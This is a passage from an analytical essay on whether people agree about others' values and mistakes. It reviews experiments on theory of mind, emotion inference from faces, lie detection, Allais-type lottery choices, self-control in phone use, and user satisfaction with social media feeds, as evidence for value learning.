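The program allows for false beliefs, random errors and a kind of impatience called *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of a future reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures the walker's impatience. Suppose k is 1, donuts are worth 10 to the walker and a meal at the cafe is worth 18. At the start, the donuts are five steps away and count for 10/6, or about 1.7. The cafe is seven steps away and counts for 18/8, or about 2.3, so the walker sets off for the cafe. At the door of the donut store, the donuts count for their full 10, while the cafe is still two steps away and counts for only 18/3, or 6, so the walker goes in.

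Evans and colleagues call a walker *Naive* if he doesn't foresee this change of mind, and *Sophisticated* if he does. A Sophisticated walker takes the detour if there is one. Otherwise, he either goes straight to the nearer donut store or walks past the other one, knowing he values the cafe enough to resist.

To infer what a walker wants, the program tries many combinations of values, beliefs, impatience and randomness, and gives more weight to those that make the observed steps likely. In the example, a Naive walker would change course at the donut store only if the cafe was worth between 13.3 and 30 to him. Below that range, he would have headed for donuts from the start, and above it he would have kept walking. From the first episode, the program infers that either the walker is behaving very randomly, or he is Naive and values the cafe only a little more than the donuts.

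### When people explain the same walk

In their first experiment, Evans and colleagues told 120 people that the walker knew all about the restaurants, and showed them two earlier trips to the cafe. Participants then rated four explanations of a new episode. They rated giving in to temptation highest when the walker ended up with donuts, and avoiding temptation highest when he took the detour.

A second experiment left out this background and asked people to write their own explanations. Thirty-one people explained the donut episode and 40 explained the detour. More of them mentioned false beliefs or ordinary preferences than temptation. Some thought the walker hadn't known about the nearer donut store, or liked the second one better. Others thought he took the long route to reach the noodle shop, found it closed and settled for the cafe. The program and the participants agreed on which three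 kinds of explanation were most plausible for each episode.

These written explanations are good evidence that people share assumptions. Infinitely many planners and reward functions fit the walk, yet few explanations fell outside the four kinds that the researchers had built into their program. The program can't represent a walker who tries to eat badly and fails, because its noise setting runs only from random to perfect choice.

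But the participants didn't agree on which explanation was right, and a helper would need to know. A walker who didn't know about the nearer store needs a map, one who prefers the second store needs no help, and one who gave in to temptation might appreciate a different route.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw three episodes in which the walker chose donuts twice and the cafe once. The program gave a 59 percent probability that he preferred the cafe, because the detour suggested that he was trying to avoid temptation. A program that did not account for temptation would have inferred that he preferred donuts. Of the participants, 54 percent said he preferred the cafe, with a reported margin of error of 7 percentage points, so the result is consistent with an even split. If each participant gave one answer, the usual 95 percent margin would be about 14 points.

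Evans and colleagues count these close percentages as a match, but the program's figure describes how uncertain one observer is, and the participants' figure describes how a group divided. If every participant had been 59 percent sure of the cafe and had named the likelier option, all 50 would have said "cafe". With a 54 to 46 split, two participants picked at random would give the same answer about 50 percent of the time, as they would by tossing coins. The experiment does show that many people don't assume that someone most values whatever he chooses most often.

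The researchers used people's judgements as the standard for their program because they assumed people are good at reading each other in simple, familiar situations. They listed finding a different standard as a priority for future work.

### Inferring desires from faces

Friends who watch a diner choose food at a buffet can also see her facial expressions. *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, a review of this research, describes how people infer the beliefs and desires behind an emotion, which some researchers call *reverse appraisal*. A happy reaction suggests that someone got what she wanted, and a surprised reaction suggests that she hadn't expected the outcome.

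Wu, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Rational Inference of Beliefs and Desires From Emotional Expressions*, tested this with stories about a woman called Grace. In the first, a plane has crashed on a route that her co-worker John often flies. Grace wants John either to live or to die, and believes he was either on that plane or on a safe one. Participants learned whether John survived, saw photographs of Grace's face, and rated how plausible each of the four combinations of belief and desire was.

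In the second story, Grace puts white powder from an unlabelled container into John's coffee at a chemical factory. She either believes the powder is sugar or believes it is poison. The researchers chose each photograph to suit a particular combination of belief and desire, and counted participants as right if they rated that combination highest.

| Story | Reactions that participants saw | Number of participants | Cases in which they identified both belief and desire |
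|---|---|---|---|
| Plane crash | To the outcome only | 52 | 2 of 8 |
| Plane crash | To what she expected, then to the outcome | 57 | 8 of 8 |
| Powder in the coffee | To the outcome only | 49 | 4 of 8 |
| Powder in the coffee | To what she expected, then to the outcome | 53 | 5 of 8 |

Participants generally worked out what Grace wanted, even from a single photograph, but had more trouble working out what she believed. In the plane story, they could tell that events had surprised her only after seeing her face change, for example from happy to sad. They made little use of surprise when a photograph blended it with happiness or sadness, although another group could see surprise in the faces when asked to look for it.

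Wu and colleagues also built a model of how people reach these judgements. It multiplies four quantities: how plausible a combination of belief and desire was to begin with, and how likely someone with that combination would be to act as Grace did, to show her first expression, and to show her second. Separate groups of people supplied these figures. The model's results correlated with participants' judgements at 0.95 or higher in each of the main experiments. For a version without the facial expressions, the correlations were only 0.09 to 0.53.

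This is stronger evidence of agreement than the walking experiment. One group judged how a woman who wanted John dead would look, another judged what a woman with that look must want, and the two groups' answers were consistent. But participants had only two desires and two beliefs to choose from, and the model was fitted to group averages, which can hide differences between individuals.

### Actions that conflict with desires

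The powder story is the closest of these experiments to the diner's case, because Grace sometimes acts against her own wishes. In half of the cases, she wants John to live but gives him what she believes is poison, or wants him to die but gives him what she believes is sugar. When participants saw only her reaction to the outcome, they got her desire right and her belief wrong in all four of these cases.

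The model shows why. Suppose John lives and Grace looks both happy and surprised, so she probably wanted him to live. If she thought the powder was sugar, there might be a 50 percent chance that she would put it in his coffee and a 30 percent chance that she would look this surprised. If she thought it was poison, the chances might be 5 percent and 60 percent. Multiplying each pair gives 0.15 for sugar and 0.03 for poison. An observer who considered the two beliefs equally likely at first should now be 83 percent sure that she thought it was sugar, because her action favours sugar more strongly than her surprise favours poison.

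This inference is sensible given those figures, since people rarely poison someone they want to keep alive. Wu and colleagues warn that the same habit can mislead observers in cases of coercion, addiction or compulsion, where people do act against their own desires. If the diner takes the cake and looks unhappy, an observer with this habit might correctly conclude that she wants to eat healthily but wrongly assume that she thought the cake was healthy, and so explain to her what is in it.

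Observers who share this habit will agree with one another, and a system trained on their labels would learn to explain away conflicts between action and desire. These are the cases where a helper most needs to distinguish values from mistakes. The experiment may exaggerate the problem, because participants could not say that someone had threatened Grace. In Evans and colleagues' first experiment, people readily accepted temptation as an explanation when they knew enough about the walker.

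### Agreement about a face and accuracy about a feeling

Grace is fictional, so nobody could check what she wanted. The "right" answers in these experiments are the ones the researchers had in mind when they chose the photographs.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) argues that much research on faces wrongly treats this kind of agreement as accuracy. It reviews the evidence on anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, separately examining how people move their faces when they feel something and what observers infer from those movements.

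Observers often agree. In an analysis of 87 experiments with more than 22,000 participants, people matched posed faces to the expected emotions far more often than chance. However, participants in 83 of the experiments had to choose from a short list, and only four experiments used spontaneous expressions. When participants choose their own words, they give the expected one less reliably and may describe a scowling face as confused or hungry.

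The link between faces and feelings is much weaker. An analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants found that people made the expected face in only about 19 percent of emotional episodes. In two studies of judo fighters who had just won a match, 8 of 55 and 25 of 119 gave the kind of smile that many people consider a sign of real happiness. Having an audience predicted these smiles better than the fighters' own reports of how happy they were did.

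Other emotion researchers object that six stereotyped faces are a poor test of what expressions can convey, because people express dozens of emotions and photographs leave out voice, posture and context. This is a fair objection to the claim that faces are uninformative, but Barrett and colleagues say instead that the meaning of a facial movement varies with the situation. The 2024 study *Face and context integration in emotion inference is limited and variable* reports that people also differ in how they combine a face with its context.

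Self-reports are also hard to check against faces, because researchers need some other measure of anger to find out whether scowling shows anger. According to Barrett and colleagues, no bodily measure reliably separates one emotion from another, so researchers most often ask people how they feel. A system that learned from such studies would indirectly rely on self-reports. If the diner says she isn't ashamed but the system classifies her expression as shame, the conflict is partly between her report and those of earlier participants.

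This also affects Armstrong's proposal to teach a system emotions before it learns values. Even if all the diner's friends agree that she looks ashamed, she may not feel ashamed.

### Labels from people who can't spot lies

Lies are a better test of observers because researchers can know who is lying. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo's *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), a review of lie-detection experiments, is usually cited for the view that people detect lies only slightly better than chance when they can judge only by how someone speaks and behaves.

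How well a system can learn from human labels depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Suppose labellers are right 55 percent of the time about both lies and truths, and their errors are random. They would then label 55 percent of the lies and 45 percent of the truths as lies, so any real sign of lying would be slightly more common among the statements they labelled as lies. With enough examples, a system could learn that sign and become more accurate than the labellers.

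If labellers share a false theory, such as that liars avoid eye contact, the system will learn that theory instead of how to detect lies, and more labels will only make it more confident. Testing it on more human labels won't reveal the problem, because a perfect lie detector would agree with these labellers only 55 percent of the time, while a system that had learned their theory could agree with them almost every time.

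Armstrong's lie-detection proposal avoids this problem as long as someone has verified the factual lies used for training.

### Observers from different cultures

Armstrong and Mindermann cite Joan Miller's 1984 comparison of how Americans and Indians explain behaviour as evidence of disagreement. Its best-known finding is that Americans more often pointed to a person's character and Indians to the circumstances. Armstrong and Mindermann quote her conclusion that the differences came from "contrasting cultural conceptions of the person" rather than from differences in information or reasoning. She also found differences between age groups, which suggests that people learn these ways of explaining behaviour as they grow up.

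Observers can explain a choice differently and still agree about what the person values. An observer who focuses on character might say the diner took the cake because she has no willpower, while one who focuses on circumstances might say the host put it right in front of her. Both can believe she wanted the salad, though the first would suggest training her self-control and the second would suggest moving the cake. But if the first observer says she took it because she is greedy, he may mean that she wants cake, in which case the two disagree about her reward function.

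Experiments on faces show that people from different cultures can also disagree about what someone intends. According to Barrett and colleagues, people on the Trobriand Islands in the South Pacific interpret a gasping, wide-eyed face as a threat, while most Western participants think the person is afraid. The two groups will therefore disagree about whether the person wants to attack or get away.

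In a study of the Hadza, a group of hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, participants heard short stories and chose the face that fitted each one. They usually chose the face Western researchers expected when one was pleasant and the other unpleasant. But only 12 of the 27 participants with the least contact with other cultures reliably matched the gasping face to a story about fear. Participants who had been to school or spoke Swahili chose the expected faces more consistently. This suggests some of the agreement seen elsewhere comes from contact with other cultures rather than a shared human nature.

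Barrett and colleagues also report that Hadza participants and the Himba of southern Africa are more likely to assume that they can't know what is in another person's mind. When they see the gasping face, they may say only that the person is looking at something. In studies from the 1960s and 1970s, researchers who got such answers asked for an emotion word instead, so the published results may make people in different cultures seem more alike than they are.

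Wu and colleagues recruited participants online and didn't compare cultures. They suspect that people everywhere can infer beliefs and desires from actions and emotional reactions, but that culture affects which reactions they expect. If so, observers from different cultures would use the same formula with different probabilities, and could reach opposite conclusions from the same facial expression.

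These findings complicate the claim that people didn't learn their shared assumptions from observation. Watching behaviour could not have proved the assumptions, but children can still pick them up from parents who say "he didn't mean it" or "she's only showing off". A child who accepts such remarks is trusting other people's accounts, so she too must start from an assumption. Even so, a system that learned from one community's labels might learn that community's habits of explanation along with anything all humans share.

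### Disagreement when nothing is hidden

Observers might disagree about the diner or the walker because they imagine different facts about them. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky's 1974 study used a gambling puzzle, the Allais paradox, which removes this source of disagreement by stating all the relevant odds. In the usual version, a person first chooses between a certain $1 million and a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. She then chooses between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million.

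Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the 10 percent chance of $5 million in the second, which is inconsistent under standard decision theory. Both options in the first choice include an 89 percent chance of $1 million, and both in the second include an 89 percent chance of nothing. Apart from these shared parts, each choice is between an 11 percent chance of $1 million and a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so someone who prefers the 11 percent chance in one choice should prefer it in the other.

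One defence of the usual answers is that a person who gave up a certain million and won nothing would feel terrible regret, and that she can reasonably pay to avoid it. The critic attributes her two answers to a fault in her planner, while the defender attributes them to a dislike of regret in her reward function. Slovic and Tversky's participants disagreed about which answers were rational even though they all had the same information. More facts about the person's choices wouldn't have settled the question.

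Observers seem to agree much more widely about anchoring, since nearly everyone who hears about the experiment with social security numbers calls the effect a bias. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that researchers discovered many biases only recently, which suggests that people don't grasp them well intuitively. People may agree that something is a mistake when a psychologist describes it clearly, but still fail to recognise it when they are shopping.

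### Agreeing on the direction but not the amount

Two observers can also agree that someone made a mistake but disagree about how serious it was. In the example of the Naive walker, any cafe value between 13.3 and 30 explains why he turned aside for donuts worth 10. One observer might put the value at 15 and another at 25, though both think he wanted the cafe and gave in to temptation.

Suppose a friend could get him to the cafe by a route that avoids the donut store, but the extra walking would leave him 8 units worse off. The first observer thinks the better meal is worth only 5 units more to him than the donuts, so on that view the friend should leave him alone. The second thinks it is worth 15 more, so the friend should suggest the detour. If experimenters asked the observers only which restaurant he preferred, they would record perfect agreement.

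Most of the evidence for agreement concerns the direction of people's preferences. Participants judged whether Grace wanted John to live or die, and whether the walker preferred donuts or the cafe, but not how strongly. This may be enough to rule out sign-reversed pairs, which would be valuable because simplicity can't, but it doesn't provide the numerical values a helper needs when helping requires a sacrifice.

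### What agreement can justify

If almost everyone judged the diner's cake to be a lapse, that would be good evidence that they used similar assumptions. Whether their agreement would also justify those assumptions depends partly on what a normative assumption is. If it helps define what a person wants, as Armstrong believes, then wide agreement is most of the justification a designer could hope for, although someone still has to decide whose agreement counts. If there is a further fact about what the diner wants, agreement supports the assumption only to the extent that people have independent ways of discovering that fact.

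If Armstrong is right that everyone interprets others with nearly the same model, people's judgements aren't independent, and asking more people adds little. Observers who use this model to interpret the diner will also tend to agree with her own account, because she applies the same model to herself. Nisbett and Wilson's participants and outsiders agreed in this way when they made the same mistakes about what caused the participants' behaviour.

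An experiment could show that everyone was wrong about a cause, but a shared mistake about values would be harder to detect. Suppose most people overestimate both their own self-control and other people's. They would agree that a diner who ate cake could easily have refused it, and infer that she must have wanted it. She might accept this herself, and her helper would keep putting out cake without anyone objecting.

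## Studies in which people judge their own choices to be mistakes

Some experimenters show people a rule or an argument that conflicts with their choices, then let them choose again. The diner who agrees with everyone that she could have refused the cake, by contrast, has heard only one side. The experimenters call a choice a mistake if the person changes it and a preference if she keeps it. This is close to what Armstrong proposed, because the person's own judgement decides what belongs to her planner and what belongs to her reward function.

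### Savage changes his answer

At a conference in Paris in 1952, the economist Maurice Allais tried his gambling puzzle on the statistician Leonard Savage over lunch. Savage gave the usual pair of answers, which broke a rule of his own theory of rational choice. He changed his mind after picturing the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. With the prizes given earlier, the tickets look like this:

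| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe option | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, gamble | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, 11% chance | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Second choice, 10% chance | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Savage ignored tickets 12 to 100, the part shared by both options in each choice, which left him with the same choice twice. The rule that shared parts shouldn't matter is called the *sure-thing principle*. Savage reversed his preference and wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) that in doing so "I have corrected an error". Allais saw no error, because a person can give up a guaranteed fortune only in the first choice.

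In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Slovic and Tversky had 29 people choose between gambles and then read an argument against their choices. Those who had broken Savage's axiom read an argument for it, and those who had followed it read Allais's argument for breaking it. Few changed their answers, and breaking the axiom remained the most common response. But the gambles were imaginary, and 29 people are too few for a reliable estimate.

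Researchers at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the experiment with 147 people, who knew they would play one of their chosen lotteries for money. At first, 60 people broke the principle and 87 followed it. After reading the argument against their own answers, 32 of the 60 switched to following it, but 33 of the 87 switched to breaking it, 31 of them by giving Allais's pair of answers. That left 61 people breaking the principle, one more than before.

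If every revision corrected a mistake, then about as many people had followed Savage's rule by mistake as had broken it by mistake. That is possible, since people differ, but many of them may have had no firm view and gone along with the argument they read. A wish to please the experimenters could explain part of both figures, but it can't explain everything, because 53 percent of those who read Savage's argument adopted his position and only 36 percent of those who read Allais's adopted his.

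### Choosing the rules first

An argument carries some authority when an experimenter makes it. To reduce the pressure to agree, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, had people choose general rules, which economists call *axioms*, before they saw any particular lottery. If a later choice broke one of those rules, the conflict would be between two of the person's own decisions.

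The 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, saw each rule as a diagram in which coloured circles stood for unknown lotteries with prizes of up to $30. They could let the rule choose for them or make the choice themselves. This decision could affect their pay, so they had a reason to accept a rule only if they were happy to follow it every time.

They then answered 33 questions about actual lotteries, which the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Suppose a black lottery offers a 20 percent chance of $10, a grey one a 40 percent chance of $6, and a white one a 20 percent chance of $7. Someone might pick black from all three, perhaps because it is obviously better than white, but pick grey when only black and grey are offered. This breaks a rule called *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, under which removing white shouldn't change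 their choice.

A participant who had accepted that rule and then broken it saw the rule and her two choices on one screen, with a note explaining what she would have chosen under the rule. She could change her lottery choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. The last three columns of the table show how participants responded to these 468 conflicts, leaving out the few cases where they did something else.

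| Rule | What it requires | Accepted the rule | Changed lottery choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant alternatives | If you pick A from A, B and C, pick A from A and B | 83% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 83% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Consistency | If you pick A over B once, always do so | 85% | 79% | 0% | 13% |
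| Dominance | Pick A if it gives a better chance of beating any given prize | 90% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | If you pick A over B, still do so when both include the same chance of C | 83% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Branch independence | If A and B both include a chance of C, replacing C with D shouldn't change your choice | 82% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| All six | | about 85% | 47% | 13% | 37% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck assume that the revised answers are better evidence of what people want, because people had more information when they gave them. On that assumption, most of the conflicts that people resolved came from mistakes about lotteries, not about rules. The assumption is normative but fairly modest, since an observer who accepts it has to trust people only when they have both of their decisions in front of them.

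When a participant leaves a conflict between a rule and her choices unresolved, we can't tell which she prefers, because she has endorsed both. Nielsen and Rehbeck suspect that many participants did this because they were tired. In a version of the experiment that charged $1 for declining a rule, participants left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last. But a person may also leave a conflict unresolved because she likes the rule in general and wants to make an exception to it, as people do with diets.

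Accepting a rule didn't help people follow it. They broke rules 30 percent of the time when they had accepted them and 24 percent of the time when they had declined them, a difference that could be due to chance. One would expect this result if the rules described people's values but they often failed to apply them when choosing, or if they had accepted the rules without much thought.

### Rules that nobody should want

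Nielsen and Rehbeck checked whether people might accept any rule they were shown, or use rules to avoid choosing, by including the opposite of each rule, such as "if you pick A over B and B over C, pick C over A". Participants accepted these opposite rules only about 11 percent of the time, so they weren't agreeing to everything.

Participants still changed their choices to fit an opposite rule in 20 percent of the 124 conflicts that involved one, and dropped the rule in 35 percent. People who accept such rules may be unusually confused, so a fairer comparison includes only those who accepted both a rule and its opposite. They changed their lottery choices to fit the real rule in 40 percent of conflicts and to fit the opposite in 19 percent. If the 19 percent measures confusion and obedience, these may also explain nearly half of the apparent corrections of mistakes in this group.

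The check gave a worse result when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran it online with 500 people, testing independence, the rule that the usual answers to Allais's puzzle break. Participants changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 31 percent of conflicts, and changed them to fit the opposite rule equally often. People who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If careful thought led people to Savage's position, the high scorers should have favoured the rule more than the low scorers did.

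Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, found that 55 of 86 papers citing the experiment used it to support the view that people break these rules by mistake. They reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time, accounting for repeated answers from the same people. For irrelevant alternatives and transitivity, participants were more likely to change their choices to fit the real rule than to fit its opposite. For the other four rules, the reanalysis found no reliable difference.

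That doesn't show that people stood by their choices under those four rules. Participants changed their choices in 79 percent of the conflicts over consistency, but the comparison with its opposite is based on only seven conflicts. The evidence on independence is stronger, because the online experiment produced 471 conflicts with the rule and 216 with its opposite. Bayle and colleagues also ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 people, and they published their plans in advance. The experiment confirmed Nielsen and Rehbeck's main results for that rule, but the effects were smaller.

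Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise that their choices conflict with a rule when the rule involves mixing lotteries, as dominance, independence and branch independence do in these experiments. If so, a person who keeps her choice may have considered the rule and rejected it, or may not have seen the conflict.

### Breaking a rule on purpose

Nielsen and Rehbeck let people reconsider only when they had accepted a rule and then broken it. This left out anyone who declined a rule, broke it and would happily do so again. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (Herweg, Hippel and colleagues, 2026) changed the design to include these people.

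They dropped the opposite rules, which might have made the real ones look good by comparison, and called the rules "choice assistants". Each participant reviewed all her choices, including those that fitted the rules, so the review didn't single out her inconsistencies. She also saw all the choices relevant to a rule together, which made it easier to notice that she had broken it more than once.

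The lotteries gave people a possible reason to break the rules. In this example, one random draw decides what both lotteries pay, so a participant can see what she would have won with the lottery she didn't choose.

| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery B | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20 percent chance of €30, but A gives a 42 percent chance of €9 and B only 38 percent, so the dominance rule requires A. But if the draw lands in the last column, someone who chose A gets nothing and knows that she could have had €30. Someone who chose B can miss out on at most €21. A person who wants to avoid regret might therefore choose B and accept a slightly lower chance of €9.

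Herweg and colleagues called a violation a mistake if the participant changed her choices to fit the rule and ended up accepting it, and intentional if she kept breaking the rule and ended up not accepting it. Among 237 participants, about a quarter of the pairs of a participant and a rule fell into one of these groups. About 70 percent of those were intentional and the rest were mistakes. The split was about even for dominance, but for branch independence nine in ten were intentional.

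"Intentional" may be too strong a word for some of these cases. Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that someone who agrees with a rule has little reason to accept it if she expects to follow it anyway. She may also prefer to choose for herself. If she then breaks the rule without noticing, or doesn't bother to change her answer, Herweg and colleagues count her as rejecting the rule on purpose.

When they kept only the people who had accepted the rule at the start, as Nielsen and Rehbeck had done, the intentional share fell by about 30 percentage points for every rule. For transitivity, it fell from 73 to 43 percent. Much of the disagreement between the two experiments therefore comes from whom they count. Some people who decline a rule reject it and others never thought about it, so excluding them all undercounts rejection and including them all overcounts it.

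The display also affected people's choices. When another 112 people chose between the same lotteries with the prizes listed in order and nothing to show which outcomes went together, none of them broke the dominance rule. The plainer display may have prevented a mistake, or it may have hidden the missed €30 from people who cared about it. As with Allais's puzzle, which interpretation is right depends on whether wanting to avoid regret belongs in a person's reward function.

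In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical investment choices for retirement, presenting the same choice in different ways. They then showed the students where their answers conflicted, without stating any rule, and let them reconsider. On average, the revised answers fitted standard decision theory better, with one exception concerning regret.

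This gives people more to go on than asking them again, which would show that answers change but not which answer is better. It also relies less on the experimenter's authority. But telling someone that two of her answers conflict still encourages her to make them consistent, even if the conflict doesn't bother her. And because the investments were imaginary, she loses nothing by changing her answers.

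### Setting some choices aside

A helper who accepts that a person's second thoughts are better than her first still needs a way to infer what is good for her from the choices she makes. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel set out a framework for this in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009).

Bernheim and Rangel say that a person unambiguously chooses x over y, written x P* y, if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the circumstances. The circumstances include things that shouldn't affect how good the options are, such as how a menu presents them or how far ahead she decides.

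Suppose the diner takes cake at the buffet, orders salad when she chooses a day ahead, and never takes boiled cabbage when either is available. Then cake P* cabbage and salad P* cabbage, but neither cake nor salad is unambiguously chosen over the other. The framework leaves cake and salad unranked, which reflects her choices more accurately than ranking them by how often she eats each.

To infer more about what a person wants, an analyst has to set some of her choices aside. Bernheim and Rangel allow this when evidence other than her choices shows that she misunderstood her options. Their example is American visitors to London who look left before stepping into the road and walk into traffic coming from the right. The visitors plainly didn't see the traffic, so stepping into the road isn't evidence that they wanted to be hit.

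If the analyst sets aside the buffet choices and keeps the advance orders, salad ranks above cake (salad P* cake). If he sets aside the advance orders instead, cake ranks above salad (cake P* salad). Cabbage ranks below both either way, because she never chose it and removing choices can't change that. The method therefore can't overturn a ranking on which all her choices agree, but it can settle a ranking in either direction when her choices conflict.

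A self-report could supply the evidence needed to disregard a choice. If the diner says, "I thought that cake was sugar-free", she is reporting a false belief, and the helper can check the label and ask what she knew. If she says she wishes she were someone who eats salad, she is reporting a meta-preference, which isn't evidence that she misunderstood anything at the buffet.

Her remark "I gave in" is harder to classify, because she knew what the cake was. The helper can treat the remark as a reason to ignore her choice at the buffet only if he assumes that temptation interferes with choice the way looking left does. He can use the framework to work out what follows from that assumption, but he has to supply the assumption himself.

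### The happier job and the better-paid one

A helper might instead call a choice a mistake if the person expects it to make them less happy. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier? What Do You Think You Would Choose?* (2012), Benjamin, Ori Heffetz, Kimball and Alex Rees-Jones asked people both questions about the same pairs of imaginary options. One pair was a job paying $80,000 that allowed seven and a half hours of sleep and a job paying $140,000 that allowed only six.

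People usually said they would choose the option they expected to be happier with. When the two answers differed, they differed in a consistent direction. For example, more people said they would take the better-paid job than expected to be happier in it. People's expectations about their sense of purpose, control over their lives, family's happiness and social status also helped predict their choices, even after the researchers accounted for their own expected happiness.

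Someone who takes the $140,000 job to pay for her children's education may know that she will be tired and less happy. A helper who treated her forecast of happiness as her reward function would call her choice a mistake and try to talk her out of it. Someone who takes the job for status might welcome the attempt. Both people choose the job and expect to be less happy in it, so the gap between choice and forecast doesn't measure error, though it is a reason to ask another question.

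A wish to appear consistent is less of a worry in this study, because it would make the two answers agree more often, and the researchers were looking for disagreement. A wish for social approval, however, could make the answers disagree more often. Some people may say that they would be happier with more sleep because they think it sounds shallow to expect happiness from money.

### Limits on tomorrow's phone use

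Field studies can check what people say about their self-control against what they do over several weeks. *Digital Addiction* (2022), by Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song, reports an experiment in which an app recorded how long about 2,000 American adults spent on their phones. The experiment focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

The researchers paid some participants to use the apps less for three weeks. These participants used them 56 minutes a day less than others did, a 39 percent reduction. They still used them 19 minutes a day less in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, which suggests that using the apps is partly a habit. These results don't show that anyone had been making a mistake, because people will give up things they value if someone pays them enough.

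Other participants received a tool for setting daily limits on their own future use, and were not paid to use it. They cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Setting a limit is closer to a judgement about their own mistakes, because a person who expects to want the right amount of Instagram tomorrow has no reason to restrict herself today. Allcott and colleagues fitted a model of habit and temptation to the results, and estimated that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use.

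Because of the recordings, participants couldn't win approval just by claiming to have cut down. But people who know that researchers are studying their screen time might still set limits to look disciplined. Keeping that up for 12 weeks takes much more effort than ticking a box in a survey, so the wish to look disciplined probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though the experiment can't rule that out.

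The figure of 31 percent also depends on treating the preferences a person has when planning ahead as correct, because the model compares her actual use with what she would do if she followed them. This is like trusting the diner's advance order over her choice at the buffet. Many people would accept that for social media, and the limits they voluntarily set are some evidence that they do. But someone planning tomorrow evening may not consider how tired or lonely she will be.

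Wishing to use an app less is weaker evidence that the use is a mistake than setting a limit on it. A student might hate the hours she spends on Instagram but stay because her friends arrange everything there. She may be right to stay as long as they stay. She would like a world without the app, but a helper who blocked it only for her would leave her out of her friends' plans.

### What people say they want in a feed

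A social media feed that ranks posts by engagement uses clicks, replies and similar behaviour as evidence of what people want to see. Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared this evidence with users' own opinions in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In early 2023, they collected the tweets Twitter's ranking system chose for each participant and the newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They asked each participant about both sets, including whether the participant wanted to see tweets like these.

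Of the political tweets the system chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent of the newest ones, and 46 percent were hostile to the other political side, compared with 38 percent. Participants said the political tweets the system chose made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer these tweets to the newest ones. Across all tweets, they slightly preferred the system's choices, so they weren't just condemning an algorithm because it seemed the right thing to do.

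The desire for social approval could still affect what respondents said about particular tweets. Someone who enjoys reading insults may not want to admit it, even in an anonymous survey, in which case her clicks would be better evidence of what she likes. But people also click on things that annoy them, and neither the clicks nor the survey can show whether she enjoys the insults or is annoyed by them.

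Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the tweets according to what participants said they wanted. The new ranking contained less anger and hostility, but it also risked showing people more from their own political side. Participants didn't use this feed for weeks and then say whether they were glad of it, so unlike Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, they had no chance to correct their first answers.

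A trial could let people use each feed for a month and then choose one to keep. Some would probably ask for less hostility and less disagreement. Few designers would hesitate to reduce hostility. To decide whether to reduce disagreement, they would have to judge whether a person's wish to hear mainly from her own side reflects her values or a bias she hasn't noticed. She may never have thought of it as either.
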